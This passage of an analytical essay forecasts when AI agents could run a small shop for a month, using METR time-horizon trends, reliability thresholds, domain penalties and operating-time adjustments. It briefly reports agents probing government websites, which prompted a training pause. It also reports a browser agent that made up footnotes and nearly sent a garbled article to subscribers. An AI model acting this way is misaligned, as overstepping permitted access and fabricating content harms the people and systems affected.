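Those dates come from the slower trend of 2019 to 2025, and recent models are ahead of them. In the simplest case, agents reach the target in June 2027, before the slowdown starts, but a slowdown would still delay a target nine doublings away. If the doubling time stays at 130 days until the start of 2028 and is 260 days after that, nine doublings end in December 2030 instead of June 2029. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on compute and data limits, projects a much sharper slowdown, with training compute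 growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If doubling times lengthened by the same factor from January 2028, the ninth doubling would end between mid-2032 and late 2033.

The model's weak point is its assumption that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without more chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against the assumption, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. This evidence is inconclusive because Anthropic may have used more compute for experiments, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Millions of AI researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips if research labour matters, but they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments if those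 are the limit.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, sees a nearer limit in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers strengthen whatever behaviour leads to correct answers. This training has been behind much of the recent progress. It started as a small share of total training compute, so developers could increase it tenfold while adding little to the total cost. Most of the budget went to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Once the two stages cost about the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total training budget several times over.

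In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could be scaled up about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that there was enough compute for perhaps one more tenfold increase after that. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the fast growth of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast yet. He also warned that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because developers spend more on running each model, a cost that matters to a small business even if a benchmark leaves it out.

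*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, argues that growth would remain rapid even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. This is a good argument against a standstill but a weaker one against a slowdown, because it removes the contribution of a rising investment share and assumes the other sources of growth continue at full speed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the threefold gain from algorithms would shrink too, since finding better algorithms takes compute.

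Developers can also slow down on purpose. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as opponents.

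So far, the pauses look too short to matter much for these projections. A two-week pause delays every later doubling by about two weeks. Pauses would have to total about 20 months to delay nine doublings as much as a 10% lengthening would. They also affect only the companies that take part. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, around or after the time of Amodei's call. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model but less useful than its predecessor in many ways.

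A longer pause, or one backed by law, could delay progress more than a short voluntary one. Companies might also keep training new agents without releasing them. Growth on METR's chart would then look slower while the best agents kept improving inside the laboratories. A shop owner who wants to buy an agent would have to wait in either case.

The evidence that growth is speeding up concerns the present, while most of the reasons to expect a slowdown apply from 2027 or 2028, so both could be right. Suppose each doubling takes 93 days until the start of 2028, in line with METR's 1.4-times estimate for all developers, and 260 days after that. Nine doublings would then be complete in July 2029, within a month of the date given by a constant doubling time of 130 days. The match depends on round numbers, but it makes the constant rate a reasonable middle assumption for the reference case. With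 METR's 1.9-times figure, the nine doublings would be complete by mid-December 2027, before the assumed slowdown began.

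## How reliable must the agent be?

The simplest case, which projects June 2027, requires only a 50% chance of success. An owner who leaves a shop to an agent will want better odds. To be more reliable at the same work, the agent needs a longer 50% horizon. METR's data allow a fair estimate of how much longer for 80% reliability, but a poor one for 99%.

An agent with a seemingly high chance of success each month can still have a low chance of getting through a year without failing. If months are independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success each month has a 7% chance of getting through all twelve (0.8¹²). At 95% a month the figure is 54%, and at 99% it is 89%. An owner who wants an 80% chance of a trouble-free year needs an agent with a 98.2% chance of success each month.

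Assuming that each month's result is independent of the others may be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent can run four shops out of five indefinitely and can't run the fifth at all. It succeeds in 80% of first months, and 80% of the shops also get through the year. Agents on METR's tasks behave partly like this, since GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and never solved others. If agents running shops behave this way too, an owner can learn a lot from a one-month trial. But unsold stock or an angry supplier can make the second month harder than the first.

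The reliability an agent needs depends on how much a failure costs. If a good month earns $2,000 and a failed one loses $8,000, the owner breaks even with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If a failed month loses $38,000, the break-even rate is 95%, and at $198,000 it is 99%. The owner can lower the threshold by setting the agent a spending limit before the month begins.

A spending limit caps ordinary losses better than it caps the cost of a lawsuit, so an owner might reasonably require different levels of reliability for different standards of success. An 80% chance of making a profit could be acceptable, but a 20% chance of defrauding customers would not be. Even if each shop had a 99% chance of avoiding a serious breach in a given month, a company with a hundred agent-run shops should expect about one such breach every month.

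### What each threshold costs in doublings

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, where hours are again human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The 50% horizon *h* then works like the half-life of a radioactive element:

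p = 2^(−t / h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 4% chance of failing in each hour. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that an agent fails a long task if it fails at any one step.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

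horizon at p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The cost of a threshold is the number of doublings between that horizon and *h*:

doublings = log₂(ln 0.5 / ln p)

For 80% reliability, the ratio in brackets is 3.1, so the 80% horizon is a little under a third of the 50% horizon, or 1.6 doublings below it. The agent's own horizon cancels out, so the gap in doublings is the same for every agent.

METR's logistic curve has a second adjustable number, the steepness β. Rearranging it in the same way gives:

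horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

doublings = log₂(p / (1 − p)) / β

Mythos Preview's horizons are 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3.1 hours at 80%, a factor of 5.2 or 2.37 doublings. At 80%, p / (1 − p) is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2, so β is 2 / 2.37, or 0.84. With this β, the formula gives how many doublings any other threshold requires. The last column of the table converts these doublings into months of waiting, for doubling times of 89, 130 and 196 days.

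| Threshold | Failure curve | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Horizon, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Months at 89 / 130 / 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Constant rate | 1.6 | 5.2 hours | 5 / 7 / 11 |
| 80% | Logistic | 2.4 | 3.1 hours | 7 / 10 / 15 |
| 90% | Constant rate | 2.7 | 2.4 hours | 8 / 12 / 18 |
| 90% | Logistic | 3.8 | 71 minutes | 11 / 16 / 24 |
| 95% | Constant rate | 3.8 | 71 minutes | 11 / 16 / 24 |
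| 95% | Logistic | 5.0 | 29 minutes | 15 / 21 / 32 |
| 99% | Constant rate | 6.1 | 14 minutes | 18 / 26 / 39 |
| 99% | Logistic | 7.8 | 4 minutes | 23 / 34 / 51 |

The reference case uses the logistic figure for 80%, 2.4 doublings, because it matches the 80% horizon that METR reports for Mythos Preview. The gap between that model's 50% and 80% horizons is fairly typical. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or 2.0 to 2.6 doublings.

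Beyond 99%, each extra nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) requires another 3.3 doublings of the 50% horizon with a constant failure rate and 3.9 on the logistic curve. If the horizon doubles every 130 days, each nine takes 14 or 17 months, respectively. To have a 99% chance of completing a task that takes a human one month of full-time work, an agent would need a 50% horizon of nearly six years of full-time human work with a constant failure rate and 19 years on the logistic curve.

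At the owner's break-even point, p / (1 − p) equals the loss from a failed month divided by the profit from a good one. Under the logistic formula, each time that ratio doubles, the agent needs another 1.2 doublings of horizon, or about five months of progress at 130 days per doubling. An owner who halves the possible loss with a tighter spending limit can therefore hand over the shop about five months earlier.

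### Why the curves are hard to tell apart

Ord noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. It could also be an artifact of averaging strong and weak testers, since mostly the strong ones succeed on long tasks.

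In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts and which allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time:

p = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. For the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means better odds than a constant one on tasks longer than that horizon but worse odds on shorter tasks, and the tasks an agent can do with high reliability are the shorter ones. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the one from the logistic fit. Closing that gap would take 4.3 doublings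 of the horizon, or about a year and a half at 130 days per doubling.

The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that nobody knows which is right at 99% reliability. Requiring both curves to pass through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons narrows the gap between their 99% horizons to a factor of two.

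Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't settle whether failure rates fall during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and never fails at another kind. If a test contains equal numbers of both at each length, the agent passes 90% of the one-hour tasks, 55% of the ten-hour tasks and 51% of the twenty-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop almost to zero on long tasks, although it is constant within each kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

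Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve only partly determines how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, and the failure rate within a task follows a Weibull curve with shape *k*. A logistic horizon curve with steepness β can then come from any *k* of at least β. For Mythos Preview, β is 0.84, so the same curve fits a falling, constant or rising failure rate. Changing the 80% horizon by less than an hour, to the four hours Naam gives, would make β exactly 1, and the model would then rule out a falling rate.

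Running the same task several times helps. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task. Two runs of a four-hour task then give the agent eight hours in which to fail, just like one run of an equally tricky eight-hour task. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time is therefore half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate rises during a task, starting afresh is safer than carrying on, and the two-run horizon is more than half as long. If the rate falls, the two-run horizon is less than half as long. Written as an equation, the chance that two runs both succeed is:

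chance for two runs at length t = chance for one run at length 2^(1/k) × t

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. (Runs launched together might fail together because of a shared server problem.) In the newer data, Zhao could make that comparison for five models, and the evidence suggested a rising rate for three of them. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models.

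Those results don't refute a falling rate, and the method relies on several assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could mean that mistakes pile up as the agent works, or that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, which METR's tasks don't allow. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) looks at individual steps and finds that failures accelerate as an agent goes on, sometimes leading to collapse within 16 steps. This gives some support to the first explanation, though a step is not a unit of human time.

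In the preprint *The reliability gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) asked how much the 50% horizon shrinks when four runs of a task must all succeed. According to Zhao, it shrinks by a factor of 2.33 on METR's older data and 2.39 on the newer data, averaged over models. That is about 1.2 doublings, or just over five months at 130 days per doubling. The horizon wouldn't shrink at all if agents either always or never solved a given task, and it would shrink fourfold if the failure rate within each task were constant. The measured factor lies between the two, so repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome more often than chance alone would produce.

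The thresholds in the table apply to a task picked at random, which might be unusually hard, so the wait can differ for someone with a particular business in mind. For a single task of fixed difficulty, Zhao's model divides the number of doublings needed under a constant failure rate by *k*. Merlet Echavarría's factors correspond to a *k* of about 1.6, so going from a 50% to a 99% chance of success would take 3.7 doublings instead of the 7.8 on the logistic curve. At 130 days per doubling, the wait falls from 34 months to 16. If the business is unusually hard, though, the agent will take longer to reach 50% in the first place.

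### How firm is the 80% horizon?

METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off a single curve fitted to an agent's results, so the 80% estimate depends on the shape of the curve and on results far from the 80% point. Thomas Kwa has said that the 80% figure was at first an afterthought.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the largest correction by distinguishing two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. At this success rate, very hard tasks lower the average more than very easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. Moss found it to be about ten times shorter at 80%, while at 50% the two horizons are the same.

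For one leading model, the typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was five minutes, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. On Moss's plain exponential trend, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 by the typical measure and in October 2030 by the marginal one. This 20-month gap shrinks to 11 months if growth accelerates, because the extra doublings then take less time.

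Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each METR task based on which models solved it, and found that human time explained 81% of the variation. But Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, rebutted Moss's original claim that METR reports something like the typical horizon and so overstates what agents can do by a factor of ten. They pointed out in the comments on the post that METR's curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, so it should already be close to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either.

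Barry had built a similar model, and his 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss combined tasks whose human completion times were measured with tasks whose times were estimated, which made difficulty look more scattered than it is. His explanation seems more likely, although neither model has had much outside scrutiny.

If Barry's factor of two applied to Mythos Preview, the model's 80% horizon would rise to about six hours, and the step from 50% to 80% reliability would shrink to 1.4 doublings. Moss's marginal measure was about one-eighth of METR's figure. The same ratio would give Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 22 minutes and make the step 5.4 doublings. At 130 days per doubling, the two estimates of how long the step takes differ by about 17 months.

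In a research note for METR, Barry showed how a few silly mistakes on very short tasks can distort the fitted logistic curve. The curve assumes that agents almost never fail such tasks, so when they occasionally do, the fit becomes too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

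Before that change, Opus 4.6's horizons were about a factor of ten apart, compared with five for Mythos Preview. Much of the difference between models is probably noise, because Barry found that giving every model's curve the same steepness predicts unseen results better than fitting each one separately, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on later data. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic doubled its models' reliability in two months. An estimate of the number of extra doublings needed for higher reliability could easily be off by half a doubling if it is derived from Mythos Preview alone. Reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would make that number smaller.

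### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. The result would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

These problems are serious. Even a perfect score on 100 attempts would not settle whether an agent succeeds 99% or 98% of the time, because a 99% agent has a 37% chance of that score and a 98% agent has a 13% chance. On the logistic curve, those two thresholds are 1.2 doublings apart, or five months if each doubling takes 130 days. One broken task in a hundred would lower a perfect agent's score to 99%. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to be confident even about the 95% threshold.

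Agents' reliability may also have a ceiling. People slip up on perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200, and Barry tried a version of METR's curve in which agents never succeed more than 99.5% of the time. If the rest of Mythos Preview's curve stays the same, that ceiling cuts its 99% horizon from four minutes to less than two. It also leaves the agent with no 99.9% horizon, because the agent can't reach that rate on a task of any length. Longer horizons at lower success rates would not change this unless the ceiling rose too.

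The preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (Mahendrakar, 2026) argues that which account of failure is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every high-reliability forecast. The table supports this. With a 130-day doubling time, switching from the constant-rate curve to the logistic one moves an 80% date by three months and a 99% date by more than seven. Ord's Weibull comparison would add another year and a half at 99%.

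All these conversions also assume that horizons at every threshold double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, and METR expects higher thresholds to follow a similar trend. The similarity between the two doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curves.

There is some evidence that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* tested agents on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each task five times with reworded instructions, and also injected faults into the agents' tools. Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly, for models from all three major providers. Customer service is closer to shop work than most of METR's tasks are, and a shop's customers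 will word the same question in different ways. If the same pattern holds for business work, the reliability term will grow over time, and the date for 99% will fall further behind the date for 50%.

The reference case requires 80% reliability because that is the highest threshold with a published horizon, though many owners would want more. If horizons double every 130 days, this requirement adds ten months to the simplest case, which is roughly the same as the year that Malo and colleagues add under their faster trend. Under the logistic curve, an owner who insists on 99% would have to wait almost two years longer.

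## How much worse do agents do on business work than on software tests?

Nobody seems to have published a measured task horizon for running a business, so any estimate of the domain penalty has to rely on other kinds of work. The penalty could be anything from 1 (no penalty) to 100 depending on which kind is used, and that choice can move a projected date by more than two years.

METR expects agents' horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In March 2025, the best agents had a horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks, but METR judged that they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

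### What the software tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can mark the results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few of the tasks punish a single mistake. A shop has competitors and limited cash, and one mistyped order can use up most of that cash. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal can change partway through a job, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

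METR has tested how much some of these differences matter, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues checked all but the shortest tasks for 16 properties that make work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone and an environment that changes by itself. The average task had about three of the 16, and none had more than eight. Among tasks of similar length, each extra property lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

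For an agent near 50% success, the eight-percentage-point drop from each extra point of messiness is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long, judging by the steepness of Mythos Preview's success curve. If running a shop has ten of the 16 properties, which seems plausible, it is seven points messier than METR's average task. That would be equivalent to making the task about 15 times as long, or 3.9 doublings. This estimate is very rough because it extends the relationship beyond the messiest task in the data, and the older agents behind the eight-point figure may have coped with mess less well than current ones do.

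Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a cleaner half and a messier half. Agents did worse on the messier half, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both. This is some of the better evidence that agents reach a given success rate later on messy tasks but don't improve more slowly on them.

Automatic marking also makes agents look better than they are. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of its work ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality. Fixing an attempt that had passed would have taken about 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer needed to do the whole job. Maintainers have also rejected about half of the agent-written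 changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark.

Those results are hard to turn into a penalty. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent could never exceed 50% success, so it would have no 50% horizon. Some of the faults also matter less in a shop, where an owner can live with an untidy spreadsheet if its figures are right. But nobody can spend 26 minutes repairing each job during the unsupervised month, so the agent itself would have to find and fix the faults that do matter.

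Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A result of zero doesn't give a horizon, since the models could have failed narrowly or by a wide margin. Most people would also fail to design a test that METR's staff would want to use. But the likely reason for the results also applies to running a shop. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, and it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A shop's bank balance is easy to check, but it may take weeks to show whether a price change was a good idea, and by then the weather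 or a competitor's sale may have affected it too.

### Horizons on other kinds of work

In 2025, METR extended its method beyond software by estimating how long people would take on the tasks in nine benchmarks. These covered software, maths contests, science questions, video, self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains, but very different horizons.

The largest gap relevant to an office was in visual computer use, where an agent looks at a picture of the screen, moves a cursor and clicks. Horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Both grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. If the same gap still applied to Mythos Preview, which has a 16-hour horizon on software tasks, its horizon on visual computer use would be between 10 and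 24 minutes.

An Epoch researcher tried agents on parts of their job in early 2026 and ran into this weakness. One task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and Epoch's own website, which takes the researcher about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

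The researcher also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, a job that would take a person several days. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. The researcher gave agents an even chance of managing that job by late 2027, but didn't expect them to have an even chance of managing the two-hour publishing job until mid-2028. If "several days" means 24 working hours, those forecasts imply a penalty of nearly 40 for the publishing job. The forecasts are one person's guesses, made with METR's computer-use gap in mind, so they add little independent support.

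A shop agent can avoid much of this penalty because banks, web shops and email services usually let programs connect to them directly, without clicking through web pages. Before the month begins, the owner can choose suppliers that allow this too. The agent will still have to click through some supplier sites and government forms. Even if it is good at everything else, failing at one of these could make it fail the whole month, unless a person types in what it dictates.

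GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from many occupations, suggests that the penalty is small. OpenAI estimates that the average task takes an expert about seven hours, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts who helped write the tasks. Parity means an even chance of matching an expert on a seven-hour office task. The model's horizon on METR's software tasks was similar, at about six hours, which suggests a penalty of about 1, or almost none.

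Parity on GDPval is an easier standard than it sounds, though. The model gets a clear request and the files it needs, then hands in a finished document. It doesn't have to discover that the customer wanted something else, or deal with the consequences of its work. Epoch points out that AI's economic effects remained muted after models reached parity, and attributes this to benchmarks using clean, closed-ended tasks so that they are quick to run. The penalty of 1 is probably about right for a business plan or a sales report, but too low for a month of trading.

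### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have recently begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' work. Naam argues from these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes on Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Google's figure covers only one period, while OpenAI has published a series.

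OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table uses METR's success curve to convert these rates into approximate horizons, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints). It then compares the results with a line through Mythos Preview that doubles every 130 days.

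| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks (130-day line) | 14 hours | 44 hours |
| Gap at 50% | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks (130-day line) | 2.7 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Gap at 80% | 13-fold | 31-fold |

The October gap at 80% is close to Naam's 33, although he uses fuller data and gets his benchmark figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 50%, the gap is smaller and hardly grows. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles about every 153 days, slightly longer than the 130 days assumed for METR's tasks.

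The 80% rows give only weak support to Naam's claim that the gap is growing rapidly, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been under six minutes, and the horizon would have doubled every 138 days, almost as fast as the METR line. Naam bases the claim on OpenAI's fuller series for June to October instead.

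Much of the gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, while a researcher estimating a job at OpenAI presumably has in mind someone who knows the code. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would reduce his 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. On METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be roughly one and a half to five hours on METR's scale, and the gap in the table would fall to between twofold and sixfold.

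For a shop, the size of the penalty depends on whose work-month is being measured. Most of the gap at OpenAI doesn't apply if a work-month means 167 hours of work by a new hire, but nearly all of it does if the work is done by a manager who has run the shop for years. The projections use METR's scale, on which a work-month is closer to the new hire's, so adding the full 33-fold penalty would overcorrect.

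People also choose which tasks to give an agent, which could bias the figures either way, and nobody has published a direct reply to Naam that works out how much this matters. If employees keep the hardest jobs for themselves, agents look better than they are. If they respond to a better agent by giving it harder or vaguer jobs, its progress looks slower, because the success rate then compares two different sets of tasks. The mix of tasks at OpenAI may well have shifted, since the median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, grew 62% in a month. A fixed set of tasks like METR's doesn't have this problem. An agent running a shop can't pass the hard jobs to a colleague, so the first bias is more worrying here.

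Grading also affects the comparison. OpenAI's success rates are estimates, and an employee judging whether an agent did useful research applies a stricter standard than a program running tests. Some requests are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, which lowers the success rate even on short tasks. If a tenth of OpenAI's requests were like that, removing them would raise the 80% horizon in the table from 16 minutes to 26. Naam already adjusts for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and reports that his conclusions don't change much with the size of the adjustment.

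A penalty remains after those allowances, and it varies a lot with the type of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If those tasks were all the same length, the difference between monitoring and writing that code would equal an 18-fold difference in horizon, within one company and one profession. A shop also needs plenty of monitoring, such as watching stock levels and checking that deliveries have arrived, so some parts of the business may be no harder for an agent than programming.

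OpenAI's internal tasks are the closest available proxy for running a business because they are real tasks from people who need the results, although they involve a different kind of work. GDPval is closer in subject because it includes ordinary office work, but it leaves out most of what makes running a business for a month difficult. Trials with actual shops measure money instead of task length, so researchers can use them to test a projected date but not to estimate a time horizon.

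### A fixed gap or a growing one

The next table converts a range of penalties into doublings and months of waiting.

| Penalty | Evidence near it | Doublings | Months at 89 / 130 / 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-contained office tasks (GDPval) | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 3.3 | OpenAI's internal tasks, with Naam's full allowance for newcomers | 1.7 | 5 / 7 / 11 |
| 10 | Reference case | 3.3 | 10 / 14 / 21 |
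| 33 | OpenAI's internal tasks, without that allowance | 5.0 | 15 / 22 / 33 |
| 100 | Visual computer use, upper figure | 6.6 | 19 / 28 / 43 |

The tenfold penalty in the reference case is a judgement. It is higher than the adjusted figure for OpenAI because running a shop also involves customers, competitors and a limited budget. It is slightly lower than the 15 suggested by the messiness ratings, and it assumes that the agent can do most of its work without a cursor. A penalty of 3 or 30 would be as easy to defend, and either would move the date by seven or eight months at a 130-day doubling time.

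All of this assumes a fixed penalty, meaning that horizons on business work and software tasks double at the same pace. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on software in April 2026 and a tenfold penalty would have a 1.6-hour horizon on business work. If both horizons double every 130 days, the agent would reach a work-month at 50% success in June 2027 on software and in late August 2028 on business work. The 14-month gap would be the same for a work-week or a work-year.

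If business horizons double more slowly, the gap grows:

gap after t days = starting gap × 2^(t/130 − t/D)

Here *D* is the doubling time for business work in days. If it is 196 days, METR's figure for all models since 2019, the gap doubles about every 13 months. It grows from tenfold in April 2026 to 22-fold in June 2027, when the software horizon reaches a work-month. The business horizon doesn't reach a work-month until mid-November 2029, almost 15 months later than with a fixed penalty, and by then the gap is more than 100-fold. In the projection formula, a growing gap means a longer doubling time rather than a larger domain term. The longer time also applies to the doublings needed for reliability, so the delay is even longer at 80% success.

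METR's comparisons mostly suggest that the penalty is fixed. Success rose at a similar pace on clean and messy tasks, and horizons for visual computer use grew about as fast as those for software. But both comparisons date from 2025, and growth has sped up since. Epoch AI found that this acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a computer can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that lack easy checks.

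If progress on business work had not accelerated at all, a doubling time near 196 days would be reasonable. OpenAI's 50% figures suggest a smaller difference. A business horizon that doubled every 153 days would reach a work-month in late January 2029, five months later than with a fixed penalty. But OpenAI's tasks are technical work at a company that trains its own agents, so progress on them may have accelerated more than progress on shopkeeping.

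## How does task length convert into operating time?

The projections so far treat a month of business as a single task that takes a person 167 hours. The operating-time term in the formula adjusts for a month that contains more work, less work, or many small jobs. The term ranges from −2.5 to +4.5 doublings, depending on how the work is counted. At 130 days per doubling, that range spans almost two and a half years.

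METR warns that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. In a January note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa describes it as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task. METR also doesn't count searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts as a long task, because many copies of an agent could divide the search between them.

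Running time can be much longer than the horizon. Rodriguez recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built a chat app like Slack in that time. The best horizons on METR's chart were then about three to six hours. If Claude worked five times as fast as a person, the run would have covered 150 hours of human work. On METR's curve, an agent with a six-hour horizon would have about a 6% chance of completing a task that long. Anthropic presumably chose a good run to publicize, and a chat app is a familiar design, so the run doesn't imply a horizon of 30 hours, let alone 150.

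### Four ways to count a month

The table gives four counts of the human work in a month of business. The last column gives the change in waiting time for doubling times of 89, 130 and 196 days.

| How the month is counted | Human hours | Doublings relative to 167 hours | Months at 89 / 130 / 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of management a day | 30 | −2.5 | −7 / −11 / −16 |
| One full-time job | 167 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
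| On duty around the clock | 730 | +2.1 | +6 / +9 / +14 |
| Around the clock, at five times human speed | 3,650 | +4.5 | +13 / +19 / +29 |

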